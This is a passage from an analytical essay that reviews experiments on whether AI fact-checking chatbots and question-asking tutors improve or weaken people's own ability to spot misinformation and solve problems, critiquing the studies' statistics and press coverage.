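To find out why the conversations worked, the researchers varied the model's instructions and found that it persuaded people much less when it could not use facts and evidence. A further experiment with nearly 1,000 people tested whether it mattered that participants knew they were talking to an AI. According to ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, the conversations worked just as well when participants thought they were talking to a human, which suggests that the content of the messages persuaded them.

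This is a clear case of people following good advice, and it shows that facts can change minds. But as with the airport photograph, people can correct a belief, even permanently, without becoming more skilled. Suppose the way a building collapsed has convinced a man that the government staged a terrorist attack. The chatbot explains what engineers found, and he changes his mind for good. He still hasn't learned how to find such evidence himself, because the chatbot chose it for him.

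Participants also became somewhat less inclined to believe conspiracy theories the conversation had not covered. This could be transfer, but it could equally be a change in response bias, since someone who has just seen a favourite theory refuted may become warier of all of them. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to test people on both true and false allegations they had never discussed with the AI.

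The film answers in the experiment by Marcoccia and colleagues were fluent and specific, and they made people much more confident of things that were wrong. Someone who has learned to check claims should respond differently to good and bad evidence, whereas someone who has only learned to trust the AI will accept both. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, note that earlier research had left open whether such conversations teach people to spot falsehoods themselves, and they tested this over a month.

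## The month-long MIT study of AI news checking

In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) gave the same people a chatbot three times over four weeks, each time also testing them on news items they had never discussed with it. The study is the most direct test so far of whether AI fact-checking weakens people's own judgment. Its best-known result is a 15-point fall in unaided accuracy. Lost skill is one of several possible explanations for the fall, and probably not the best one.

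The MIT Media Lab team began with a single-session study. In *Can dialogues with AI systems help humans better discern visual misinformation?* (2025), Rani, Danry and colleagues asked 80 people to judge four news items, discuss each with a chatbot for three rounds and judge it again. Accuracy rose from about 60% to 90%. On four new items without the chatbot, accuracy was about 60%, not significantly different from the start (p = 0.88). After one session, people were neither better nor worse at spotting fakes on their own, and the researchers thought longer exposure might have more effect.

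### Three sessions with a persuasive chatbot

The researchers recruited 105 adults in the United States and Britain through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Of these, 28 dropped out and the researchers excluded ten more for failing attention checks. The remaining 67 completed a session of about 40 minutes at the start, another after two weeks and a third after four.

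Each news item was a picture with a caption from MiRAGeNews, a collection of 12,500 real and AI-generated pairs. In every session, participants first judged four items alone, two real and two fake, and said how confident they were. They then discussed each item with the chatbot for up to nine rounds and judged it again. Finally, they judged four new items without the chatbot. The second and third sessions ended with two extra items from the previous session, but the researchers left these items out of the analysis.

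The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and could search Google. Its instructions were to persuade people "very effectively" of the correct answer, or to reinforce their view if they were already right. For example, one participant thought a real picture of voting in Kyrgyzstan was probably fake because there were soldiers in it. The chatbot replied that news outlets had reported the vote and that soldiers often guard elections in unstable countries. By the end, the participant was 100% confident that the picture was real.

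Another participant had correctly judged an item about the World Economic Forum to be fake. The chatbot spent the whole conversation explaining what the forum does and never mentioned anything wrong with the picture. The participant's confidence rose from 60 to 75, but the conversation probably taught them little that would help them spot another fake.

The researchers also made sure the chatbot would be right by having it classify 55 items and removing the six it got wrong. Participants were therefore sensible to accept its verdicts, and had little reason to keep judging for themselves while it was available. Everyday chatbots make more mistakes, and the study did not test how well people would catch them.

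Most of the chatbot's advantage came from search. In a preliminary test of the same instructions, GPT-4o classified every item correctly when it had the picture and could search for the headline. With the picture but no search, it got 43% right and declined to answer on another 21%. The participants had the picture but, according to the chatbot's instructions, couldn't look anything up either.

One participant wrote in the last session that the AI had taught them to check whether other credible sites carry a story. The woman with the photograph of the closed bank could do this at home, and it would probably help her more than examining the picture. But if participants couldn't search during the unaided test either, learning to check other sources wouldn't have raised their scores, and the study couldn't have detected that they had learned it.

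### Just after the chatbot, and two weeks later

Rani and colleagues compared each participant's accuracy with that person's own average, so stable differences in ability between people don't affect the results.

| Comparison | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| With the chatbot, against the same items before it | +22.4 points in week 0, +15.3 in week 2, +26.1 in week 4 |
| New items just after the chatbot, week 4 against week 0 | −15.3 points (p < .001) |
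| Items before the chatbot, week 4 against week 0 | −6.8 points (p = .127) |

The first row shows that people's accuracy rose by an average of about 21 points when they used the chatbot. The gain was slightly larger in week 4 than in week 0, so the researchers suggest that the chatbot's persuasive effect may have grown over time. However, the chatbot added more in week 4 because people started that session 6.8 points lower. Their accuracy with the chatbot was about three points lower than in week 0.

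The headlines came from the second row, which shows how people judged new items a few minutes after finishing four conversations with the chatbot. The third row describes people who had not used the study's chatbot for two weeks, so it comes closer to measuring lasting unaided skill. If the conversations had weakened that skill, the loss should still have appeared when people came back.

Scores measured before chatbot use fell, but the 95% confidence interval implied by the p-value runs from a fall of about 16 points to a rise of about 2. The true change could therefore be zero, or as large as the fall in scores measured just after chatbot use.

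Rani and colleagues see signs of partial recovery between sessions, which would point to tiredness or a lapse in effort rather than lost skill. But the evidence for recovery is also weak. The two falls differ by 8.5 points, and a gap that size could easily arise by chance (p is roughly 0.17 if the two estimates are independent). Only one fall is statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the two differ.

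The study gives better evidence that people failed to improve than that they got worse. By the last test, they had discussed 12 items with an accurate and patient chatbot, and neither of their unaided scores had risen. Unless the later items were harder, the confidence intervals make a useful gain unlikely.

Press coverage did not clearly distinguish the two unaided measures. MIT News reported that by week four, performance without AI had declined by 15 points "compared to before the study started". The researchers' baseline was the new items in the first session, which people judged after discussing four items with the chatbot. The result closest to a comparison with people's ability before the study is the 6.8-point fall, which was not significant. The team's summary, MIT Media Lab's *Does using AI help us learn or just get quick answers?*, correctly describes a decline in performance "immediately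 after using AI".

Coverage of the study soon dropped the qualification entirely. MIT News summarises a story in the magazine Fast Company as reporting a 15% decline in people's ability to detect fake news without AI.

### Why people missed more fakes

Nearly all of the drop in accuracy just after people used the chatbot was on fakes. Accuracy on fakes fell by 12.9 percentage points with every two-week step (p < .001), or about 26 points over the month, while accuracy on real items fell by 1.5 points per step (p = .62), or 3 points over the month. Each person judged only two new fakes per session, so by the end of the month there was about one extra missed fake per session for every two people.

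One less worrying explanation is that people had become more trusting. They had just watched the chatbot explain odd details in real pictures, such as the soldiers in Kyrgyzstan, and might have become more likely to answer "real" whatever they saw. That would be a change in response bias rather than discernment, and d′ can help distinguish the two. Suppose that in week 0 people caught 70% of fakes and wrongly called 30% of real items fake. The last row applies the changes the researchers measured to these invented starting levels.

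| | Fakes caught | Real items called fake | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 0 | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0 |
| Week 4, if people had only become more trusting | 44% | 12% | 1.05 | 0.67 |
| Week 4, with the measured changes | 44% | 33% | 0.29 | 0.29 |

Accuracy on real items fell by 3 points, with a confidence interval from a fall of about 15 to a rise of about 9. It would have risen by about 18 points if people had only become more trusting. A greater tendency to answer "real" could explain the result on its own only if people had been nearly perfect on real items to begin with, leaving little room to improve. People probably did become somewhat more inclined to answer "real", since c rises in the last row too, but they also became worse at telling real items from fake ones.

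A lower d′ still doesn't prove lost skill. It would also fall if people looked less carefully, or if the fakes became more convincing.

The second possibility deserves more attention than it has had. The researchers spread 49 items over the three sessions, or roughly eight fakes per session. If everyone in week 4 drew from the same pool of eight fakes, and those happened to be more convincing, accuracy on fakes would fall while accuracy on real items stayed the same, which is what the researchers found. Scores before participants used the chatbot would probably fall as well, as they did.

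Some fakes may be much easier to catch than others. If the share of people who catch each one varies with a standard deviation of 20 points, the averages of two sets of eight will often differ by 10 points by chance, however many people take the test. A gap of 26 points would still be unusual. The researchers' analysis adjusted for differences between people but not between items, so its p-values overstate how certain the decline is. Giving different participants the same items in different weeks would have removed the problem.

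### Skill, boredom or the calendar

The study had no control group judging the same items over the same four weeks without a chatbot, so nobody knows how much the participants' performance would have declined anyway.

Some decline in effort seems quite likely. The new items always came last, after four conversations of up to nine rounds each. Tiredness within a session can't explain the result alone, because people were presumably also tired at the end of the first session. But by the third they knew the routine, and many may have wanted to get through it. They received $8 per session and a $3 bonus for completing all three, so bored participants could earn the full amount without looking hard at the last few pictures.

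The loss of 28 participants can't have produced the fall, because the analysis compared each person with themselves. It could make the result less typical, though, if people who finish a month-long online study for a small bonus respond differently to a chatbot from people who drop out.

The participants had only 12 conversations with the chatbot in a month, so a change of habit seems more likely than deskilling. Venet Osmani suggested the same about the Polish doctors. A change of habit would still matter, because people who check one post with AI often read the next one right afterwards without it.

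Rani and colleagues compare their result with the Polish colonoscopy study. They describe it as showing that doctors became worse at detecting cancer on their own, but the decline was in adenoma detection. The parallel is still apt in one respect, since neither study had a comparison group without AI.

### Checking the number of ratings

The reported number of ratings is too high for 67 people. Rani and colleagues say they analysed 4,536 ratings, or 1,512 in each phase. With four items per phase in each of three sessions, 67 people would produce 804 ratings per phase and 2,412 in all. It would take 126 people to produce 4,536 ratings, but the researchers recruited only 105.

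Other numbers do fit 67 participants. The researchers counted 7,203 exchanges between participants and the chatbot, averaging nine per item, which is close to the 7,236 expected if 67 people each discussed 12 items for nine rounds. The test for the decline just after using the chatbot has 589 degrees of freedom. Adding the 67 personal averages and one slope that the model estimates gives 657 ratings, a plausible total for 67 people after the researchers removed items that participants had already seen. The main result therefore seems to come from the right people, and the mistake is probably in the description.

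The team's published code suggests that the extra ratings came from a second group of participants. In *Dialogues with AI and Misinformation Discernment*, a guide to that code, Rani, Danry and colleagues call the paper's main results the "persuasive-condition" analyses and list a separate comparison of two conditions. A second group of 59 people would bring the total to 126.

That group may have used a different chatbot, because in 2025 the team planned to test one designed to encourage critical thinking. It is unlikely to be a no-AI control group, since the code estimates effects for each condition in each phase, including the phase with AI. Comparing the two groups could still help show whether the decline depends on how the chatbot talks to people. If both groups declined equally, the chatbot's persuasive style would be an unlikely cause.

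### What participants said about learning

After each session, the researchers asked participants whether the AI had taught them to identify false information and how they had been thinking during the conversations. They compared each person's answers from weeks 0 and 4 and sorted all 67 participants into five groups.

| Group | People | How their answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive learners | 18 | From doubting the AI to saying it had taught them something |
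| Consistently collaborative learners | 12 | Positive throughout |
| Growing skeptics | 8 | From open to critical |
| Persistent self-reliant learners | 15 | Used the AI only to confirm their own view |
| Dependency developers | 14 | From active to passive |

The counts add up to 67, so each person should belong to only one group. But participant P6 appears as an example of both a growing skeptic and a persistent self-reliant learner, and P48 as an example of both a growing skeptic and a dependency developer.

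P48 is the more serious case, because the researchers use the same words as evidence for opposite conclusions. In week 4, P48 wrote that the chatbot had checked the stories, which left P48 "fairly passive", and that it had not taught them much about examining the pictures. The researchers present this under one heading as someone reasserting their independence from the AI, and under another as someone becoming dependent on it. MIT News quotes from the same answer as a participant's admission of growing passivity. Both readings are possible, so it is hard to put much weight on the finding that a fifth of participants developed dependency.

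The groups also depend on what people said rather than on how they scored. The decline in performance is an average for all 67 people, so the 18 progressive learners, who felt they had improved, may have declined more than the others, less, or not at all. Each person saw only six new fakes over the whole study, which is hardly enough to measure individual change. Yet Rani and colleagues call the 18 a concerning case of people who felt they were improving while they got worse, and MIT News likewise reports that about a quarter of participants felt this way "even as their performance declined".

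A count of keywords in the conversations has similar problems. By this count, participants' agreement with the chatbot rose from 23.0% in week 0 to 28.5% in week 4, which the researchers interpret as a shift towards uncritical acceptance. The keywords for agreement included "yes", "okay", "true" and "correct", so "that can't be true" could count as agreement. The chatbot also often ended its messages by asking whether its explanation had helped, which invites a "yes". And because the researchers had removed every item the chatbot got wrong, participants who agreed more often may just have noticed that it was usually right.

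### Questions that went with better detection

In many conversations, the chatbot asked questions as well as lecturing. To find out which strategies went with better judgment later, the researchers used a language model to label each conversation for 21 of them, such as asking about shadows in the picture or playing devil's advocate. They then calculated how strongly each strategy correlated with accuracy on fakes, both with the chatbot and afterwards. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

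| What the chatbot did | Conversations | Correlation with accuracy, chatbot present | Correlation with accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked guiding questions, such as which details the user could verify | 40 | −0.18 | 0.29 |
| Probed the user's reasoning over several messages | 44 | −0.12 | 0.19 |
| Asked about signs of manipulation in the image | 11 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Asked what the user already knew | 33 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
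| Asked the user to consider the source | 9 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Asked how confident the user was | 21 | −0.11 | −0.42 |
| Played devil's advocate | 6 | −0.56 | −0.24 |

Guiding questions were associated with lower accuracy during the conversation but higher accuracy afterwards. This pattern is familiar in education research, where harder practice can slow people down at first but still help them learn. Questions about people's confidence were associated with clearly lower accuracy later. Rani and colleagues suggest that such questions draw attention to how certain people feel rather than to clues they could reuse.

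These results are useful for choosing what to test next, but they are weak evidence that any strategy works. The sample is much smaller than one might expect from the study's thousands of exchanges. The researchers report that guiding questions appeared 40 times, in 83.3% of conversations, which implies a total of 48 conversations. Participants should have had about 800. With 48 observations, a correlation has to exceed about 0.28 to be statistically significant, so the 0.29 for guiding questions is barely significant. Its confidence interval runs from almost zero to about 0.5.

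Testing 21 strategies also makes false alarms likely, since about one would be expected to reach significance by chance even if none had any effect. The −0.42 for confidence questions is harder to dismiss (p is about 0.003), but it narrowly misses the usual strict threshold for 21 tests, 0.05 divided by 21, or about 0.0024.

Some of the comparisons rest on very few conversations. Guiding questions appeared in 40 of the 48, so their correlation depends on how people did after the other eight. The correlation for probing depends on just four. The researchers also decided to leave out strategies that appeared fewer than ten times, but they report results for two of these. One is devil's advocate. Its correlation of −0.56 with the chatbot present is the largest in the table, but they describe it as providing "no assisted benefit".

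A larger sample would make the correlations more precise but would not show what caused them, because the chatbot chose its questions in response to what each person wrote. People who wrote thoughtful answers may have prompted more guiding questions and may also have looked more closely at the next picture. Guiding questions would then correlate with better detection even if people learned nothing from them. Similarly, the chatbot may have asked people how sure they were when they sounded unsure, and unsure people may have done worse later whatever it asked.

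The language model labelled only 44% of conversations as containing confidence questions, which is puzzling because in the published examples the chatbot opens and closes every conversation by asking for a confidence rating from 0 to 100. The model may have counted only extra questions in between, or it may have labelled the conversations inconsistently.

Valdemar Danry, who led the study with Anku Rani, told MIT News that AIs that "tell" are more likely to foster reliance, while those that "ask" are better at getting people to learn. That may well be true, but every participant in the published analysis used a chatbot with the same instructions to persuade. To find out whether the questions themselves help, researchers would have to randomly assign people to a chatbot that asks or one that tells.

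## Assistants that ask questions or hold back answers

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had already run an experiment of this kind in 2023, using logical arguments instead of news (*Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*). It compared a verdict design with a scaffolding design, in which the assistant asks questions, gives hints or shows a method so that the user does part of the reasoning. The 204 participants judged whether statements on divisive subjects were logically valid. Some had no help, some saw explanations from an AI that was always right, and some saw the same kind of information turned into a question.

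An invented statement shows the difference.

| | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| Statement | A thief robbed a tourist at a night market last week, so night markets make cities dangerous. |
| Explanation | This argument is invalid, because one robbery at one market does not show that night markets make cities dangerous. |
| Question | If a thief robbed one tourist at one market, does it follow that night markets make cities dangerous? |

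People who saw questions were better at spotting flawed arguments than either of the other groups. This is surprising because people who saw explanations could have caught every flaw by copying the AI. They must have sometimes overruled it or not read it properly. To answer the question, a reader has to compare one robbery with a claim about all night markets, and she may find a flaw more convincing when she spots it herself.

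But asking people whether an argument follows also hints that it doesn't. The gain Danry and colleagues report is on flawed arguments, and it would also appear if the questions only made people more willing to call any argument invalid. According to MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, the questions also made people want to check more sources, which could be sensible caution or a more general suspicion.

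The experiment measured people's accuracy while they had the AI's help. The AI had already found the weak step in each argument and based its question on it. Someone who answers well can recognise a flaw when asked about it, but she may not know what to ask about the next argument without the AI.

### Committing to an answer first

Skitka's team found that telling people to verify an aid's instructions did not reduce their errors. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) varied when people could see an AI's suggestion. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI, which was sometimes wrong, suggested replacements.

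One group worked without the AI. Two groups saw its suggestions and explanations immediately, and one of these also saw a note whenever the AI was uncertain. Of the other three groups, one had to choose an answer before seeing the AI's and could then change it, one had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion, and one had to wait 30 seconds for it while seeing a message that the AI was processing the image.

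People who faced an obstacle followed fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions than people who saw its suggestions immediately, but they still followed some when they would have done better alone. Buçinca and colleagues think people rarely weigh each suggestion on its merits. Instead, people form a general opinion of the AI's competence, which an explanation can raise whether or not it makes sense. In their view, an obstacle gives people a reason to look at the particular case.

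The main result combines all three obstacles, so it supports obstacles in general more strongly than it supports committing to an answer first. Still, committing first is the easiest of the three to use at home, and Brashier's participants also remembered more when they saw a label after giving their own rating.

People who have already committed to an answer may stick to it even when the AI correctly disagrees. Asking questions or holding back answers improves people's accuracy only if it makes them more suspicious of the AI's wrong answers than of its right ones.

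People also gave the worst ratings to the designs that most reduced their reliance on wrong suggestions. The benefits were larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. People who dislike checking things therefore seem likely to gain less from a design that makes them check, and are also the most likely to stop using it.

### The case for and the case against

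An assistant can also hold back its verdict by arguing both sides. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, using claims that people had written from Wikipedia articles to fool others. They randomly divided 80 people into five groups of 16, and each person judged 20 claims, half of them true. The AI was ChatGPT 3.5, so its accuracy is out of date.

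One group saw only the claims, another saw ten relevant paragraphs from Wikipedia, and another saw ChatGPT's verdict with a short explanation.

| | Correct overall | Correct when ChatGPT was right | Correct when ChatGPT was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% | not compared |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.53 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.01 |

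ChatGPT's explanations raised accuracy as much as the paragraphs did, in less than half the time. But when the explanations were wrong, people did worse than if they had guessed. Many said the explanation looked convincing, or that they knew nothing about the subject and so trusted it.

The fourth group saw two ChatGPT arguments side by side, one that the claim was true and one that it was false, with no verdict. They were less likely to be misled where ChatGPT's ordinary explanation was wrong, but overall they were no more accurate than people who read only the paragraphs. The fifth group, who saw both the paragraphs and the ordinary explanation, were no more accurate either.

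One true claim was that only one spacecraft had visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. ChatGPT's argument against it was that more than one spacecraft had already been there, because future missions had been proposed, and that Neptune's 14 moons contradicted the claim that it has more than 13. A careful reader can see that this is nonsense and may get some practice at spotting bad arguments. But a reader who is in a hurry, or reading about an obscure subject, may just pick one of two confident paragraphs.

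Withholding the verdict also sacrifices more accuracy as AI improves. ChatGPT's verdicts were right on 78% of the claims, so someone who copied all of them would have been more accurate than the people who read its explanations or those who read Wikipedia. The best chatbots now do much better than that on plain questions about the news. Two-sided answers make most sense where chatbots remain unreliable, such as on rumours that start from a false premise, but a chatbot would have to detect those cases to switch to a two-sided answer.

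A verdict may also teach people if the explanation addresses the mistake they were about to make. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) tested explanations of how the AI's reasoning differed from the answer a person would probably give. Compared with ordinary explanations, these improved people's own decision-making skills without making their decisions less accurate. The MIT chatbot's point about soldiers guarding elections was an explanation of this kind. But the comparison was with ordinary explanations, so people might have learned just as much by practising without AI.

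### The cost in time and goodwill

In *It Matters How You Say It* (2026), people evaluated claims with AI answers written in several styles. They took longest when the AI replied with questions (Socratic questioning) or offered alternative interpretations. They especially disliked these two styles, and one participant wanted an answer with "no additional questions". The study treats extra time as a sign of effort, but people can also take longer because they are confused or annoyed.

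*Iffy-Or-Not* (2025) tested a browser extension on 18 people. The extension highlights dubious reasoning on a web page, suggests searches to test it, and offers questions to think about. People read more attentively with the extension, but some disliked it because it did not fit what they wanted from the page.

Participants often say that such tools made them think harder, but this is weak evidence that they did. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared several ways of making people stop and consider a writing assistant's plans. People reported more critical thinking with each design than with none, and the increases were similar. With the design based on "what if" questions, they described a different kind of thinking from the one it was meant to encourage.

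Danry now sees limits to the approach too. Danry and Maes (2026) argue in *Augmenting Intuition* that prompts to reflect are effective but take effort, interrupt what people are doing, and do not directly improve the intuitions behind most judgments. This matters for news because people judge nearly everything in a feed at a glance. The woman with the photograph of the closed bank may welcome five questions about it if her savings are there, but she won't answer that many about every post.

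### A maths tutor that gave hints

The evidence above covers how people judge while they have the assistant. The best-known trial of what happens afterwards, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), involved nearly 1,000 pupils in mathematics lessons. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, it took place in a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023, with about 50 classes and four 90-minute sessions.

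A control group of pupils practised with textbooks and notes. A second group had GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT and would give full answers. A third had GPT Tutor, which gave hints one step at a time. Both programs ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The pupils then took exams without AI.

| Compared with the control group | Practice score, with the AI | Exam score, without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
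| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

These are percentages of the control group's score, not percentage points. GPT Tutor more than doubled pupils' practice scores, but those pupils did no better in the exam than pupils who had practised from a textbook. Judged by practice scores alone, both programs would have seemed highly effective. Pupils with GPT Base seem to have made a similar mistake, since they did not realise that their exam performance had suffered.

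Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils used GPT Base as a "crutch". It is less clear that the hints prevented the loss. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, explains that GPT Tutor's instructions also included the solution to each problem and the mistakes pupils commonly made. GPT Base had to work out its own answers, some of which were wrong. The two chatbots therefore differed in the accuracy of their information as well as in whether they gave answers or hints.

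Pupils took each exam at the end of the same session, so the 17% measures what they had learned in the previous hour. It does not show that GPT Base made them forget mathematics they already knew.

### Giving up sooner

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the first two, participants solved a series of fraction problems, and some could use GPT-5 in a sidebar, where it had already been given the solutions. The researchers then removed the AI without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on correct answers.

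| Last three problems, no AI for anyone | Solved | Skipped | Solved, of those attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, after using AI | 57% | 20% | 71% |
| First experiment, never had AI | 74% | 11% | 83% |
| Second experiment, after using AI | 71% | 10% | 79% |
| Second experiment, never had AI | 77% | 7% | 83% |

The large gap in the first experiment is misleading. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but weak participants with AI could pass by copying its answers. The researchers excluded 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 with AI, which left the AI group with more people who were bad at fractions. For the second experiment, they screened everyone with a short test before the AI was available. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, though it remained statistically significant (p = 0.019).

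About half of each gap comes from skipped problems, so some of the loss reflects reduced effort. The difference in skipping was not significant in the second experiment. But the third tested reading comprehension, which is closer to checking news than solving fractions is, and people who had used AI did worse alone again and gave up more often.

These sessions lasted 10 to 15 minutes, far too short to establish deskilling. The control group had also just done a dozen problems by hand, while many people with AI had done hardly any. Some may have been annoyed when the AI was taken away, since they gained nothing by working on the last three problems without it.

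In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked people how they had used the AI. The 61% who mostly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone. The 27% who asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, close to the control group's 77%. This resembles the result with the hint-giving tutor, except that these people chose how to use the AI.

The remaining 12% had access to the AI but said they never used it, and they solved 89% of the final problems. That was 12 points better than the control group, but the AI can hardly have caused the difference, since both groups had practised alone. They were probably more able or more determined to begin with, even though the groups' scores on the easy opening test did not differ significantly. People who ask for hints may differ in the same way from people who ask for answers.

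### Improving, but by less

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, tested how well 124 people solved logic puzzles on their own before and after a 20-minute session in which some could ask an AI for help. Each puzzle required putting six objects in order using five clues, and each request to the AI revealed the correct position of one object. A solved puzzle earned one point. To see whether price would discourage requests, the researchers charged one group 0.1 points (about 1.5 cents) per request and another 0.18 points (about 2.7 cents).

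Between the first and last phases, the number of objects people placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 in the control group (no AI), 1.66 in the group with expensive AI and 1.32 in the group with cheap AI. Without a control group, researchers might have credited the AI for these gains. The comparison suggests that people with cheap AI improved about a third less than they would have without it.

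However, that difference could easily be due to chance. Wu and colleagues report p < 0.10 on a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the direction they expected. On the usual two-sided test, p would be about 0.2. The groups were equally accurate in the last phase, but people who had had cheap AI took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for people without AI and 87 for people with expensive AI. About 33 of the 82 people with access apparently never asked for help, which would make any effect of the AI harder to detect.

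The researchers also found that people who spent more of their time thinking before asking for help improved more. After accounting for this and for starting ability, they found no association between the number of requests and improvement. Because the researchers didn't assign anyone to think for longer, this doesn't establish that people can ask as often as they like if they try first. Keener participants may have both thought more and learned more.

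### Telling people how much they rely on AI

GPT Tutor limited what pupils could get from the AI. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) left the answers available and tried to change how often people asked for them. Their 704 participants practised fractions and then took a test alone. A control group practised without AI, while everyone else had an assistant that explained how to approach each problem and gave a complete solution only if asked.

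Between problems, some participants saw feedback on how much help they had requested so far and what that meant for their learning, with a prompt to think about whether they understood the method. Some could earn points for working independently. A correct answer earned ten points with no AI or only general guidance, five after asking for an intermediate result, and one after asking for the complete answer. Other participants had both the feedback and the points, or neither.

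The feedback reduced requests for complete answers (odds ratio 0.47) and improved test performance (odds ratio 1.51). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If people without feedback asked for the answer to half of the problems, an odds ratio of 0.47 would lower that to about 32%. If they got 60% of the test right, an odds ratio of 1.51 would raise that to about 69%. There was no evidence that the points changed either outcome.

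This suggests that some people ask for answers because they don't realise how little they are practising, which is consistent with the finding that pupils did not notice GPT Base had lowered their exam scores. But the odds ratios only compare people with and without feedback. They show that feedback made using the assistant less harmful to learning, not that using it was better than practising without AI.

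A fact-checking chatbot could easily give the same kind of feedback, such as telling the woman that she has asked for 20 verdicts this month and opened a source for two of them. She might not care, though, because she is trying to find out whether her bank has closed, while Maier's participants knew they were practising fractions.

### Learning modes and two years of Khanmigo

AI companies already market chatbots that ask questions. Maier and colleagues mention ChatGPT's Study Mode, Gemini's Guided Learning and Claude's Learning Mode, which all emphasise guiding questions and supporting the learner's own reasoning. They also cite research on two drawbacks of withholding answers. It can discourage weaker learners and make them more dependent on the system, and people can get round it when an unrestricted assistant is available. Most users of these products have access to an unrestricted assistant.

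The largest trial of such an assistant tested Khanmigo, a tutor that the education charity Khan Academy built to ask guiding questions and withhold answers. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, followed pupils in 18 middle schools in Tennessee for two school years. In each school, they randomly chose one or two of the three grades to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo during daily remedial maths sessions. The other grades kept their usual sessions, which in most schools included some practice software without a conversational AI.

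The pupils assigned to Khanmigo did slightly better on the district's maths tests, by 1.3 national percentile ranks per term. The estimated gain from a full year of active participation in the second year was 0.14 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. These results are much better evidence about lasting skill than an exam at the end of a lesson, and they show no sign that two years with an AI tutor did harm.

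It does not show that the AI helped. Pupils in the Khanmigo grades did about 30 extra minutes of Khan Academy practice a week, and earlier estimates suggest that that much practice would have produced similar gains without Khanmigo. Khan Academy argues that the 0.14 could be read as a benefit beyond that of other educational software, because many control pupils used such software. That may be true of the whole program, but it does not separate the chatbot's effect from that of the exercises.

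The pupils made little use of Khanmigo. Although 96% tried it at least once, the median pupil sent it a message on only a third of practice days and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on suggested prompts, and 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. In January 2026, Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically, but this did not detectably change how often pupils used it.

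Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, told Chalkbeat that the study had highlighted "how much motivation matters". The charity has since redesigned the program to bring Khanmigo more actively into pupils' practice. The pupils in the study had a teacher in the room, a timetabled session and a tutor one click away. Someone checking a rumour on her phone has no teacher or timetabled session, and she can just as easily open a chatbot that simply gives her an answer.

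### Why avoiding harm is not enough

Suppose pupils can solve 40% of a set of problems before a lesson. Those who practise from a textbook or with a hint-giving tutor reach 60%, while those with an answer-giving chatbot reach 50%. The chatbot's users have learned half as much as they would have from the textbook, and the tutor's users have learned the same amount as they would have from it. Bastani's exam results look much like this.

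Matching the control group is still a respectable result in a classroom, because the control group is learning. The same result may have little value for news readers. People who scroll through a feed without AI aren't doing exercises and rarely find out which of their judgments were wrong, so they may not improve at all. An assistant that left people no better than that would have built no skill. If it also took longer than a verdict and irritated them, most people would be better off with the verdict.

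Some AI tutors seem to build skill. Oreopoulos and Low describe an experiment in which Harvard students learned about twice as much from an AI tutor designed for their physics course as from a well-taught class, judged by a test immediately afterwards. They also cite a maths tutor on WhatsApp that raised scores in Ghanaian schools by about 0.36 standard deviations. Both tutors had specific material to teach and time set aside for teaching it, unlike a general chatbot that replies to a question with another question.

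There is little direct evidence that people learn more from an assistant that asks questions than from one that gives answers. Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, describe a small study in which people learned less from a Socratic chatbot than from one that answered their questions, because most users of the Socratic chatbot disengaged. Apart from Bastani's trial, they found no adequately powered randomised trial that compared the two kinds of assistant on what people could later do alone.

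### From fractions to photographs

Fractions are convenient for these experiments because a method learned on one problem, such as finding a common denominator, will always work on similar ones. There are few such rules for judging news, and some stop working. Looking for garbled lettering was a good way to spot AI-generated pictures until image generators began to render text correctly, and a tutor that had drilled people in it would have left them overconfident.

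Participants in these experiments also got much better feedback than people get in ordinary life. Liu's participants saw the correct solution whenever they got a problem wrong, and Wu's saw it after every puzzle. They could therefore learn from their mistakes without an assistant, which is partly why the control groups did so well. Without such feedback, a reader who works through a chatbot's questions and reaches the wrong conclusion may become more confident in it. The chatbot could give its verdict at the end, but the reader could then skip the questions and wait for the verdict.

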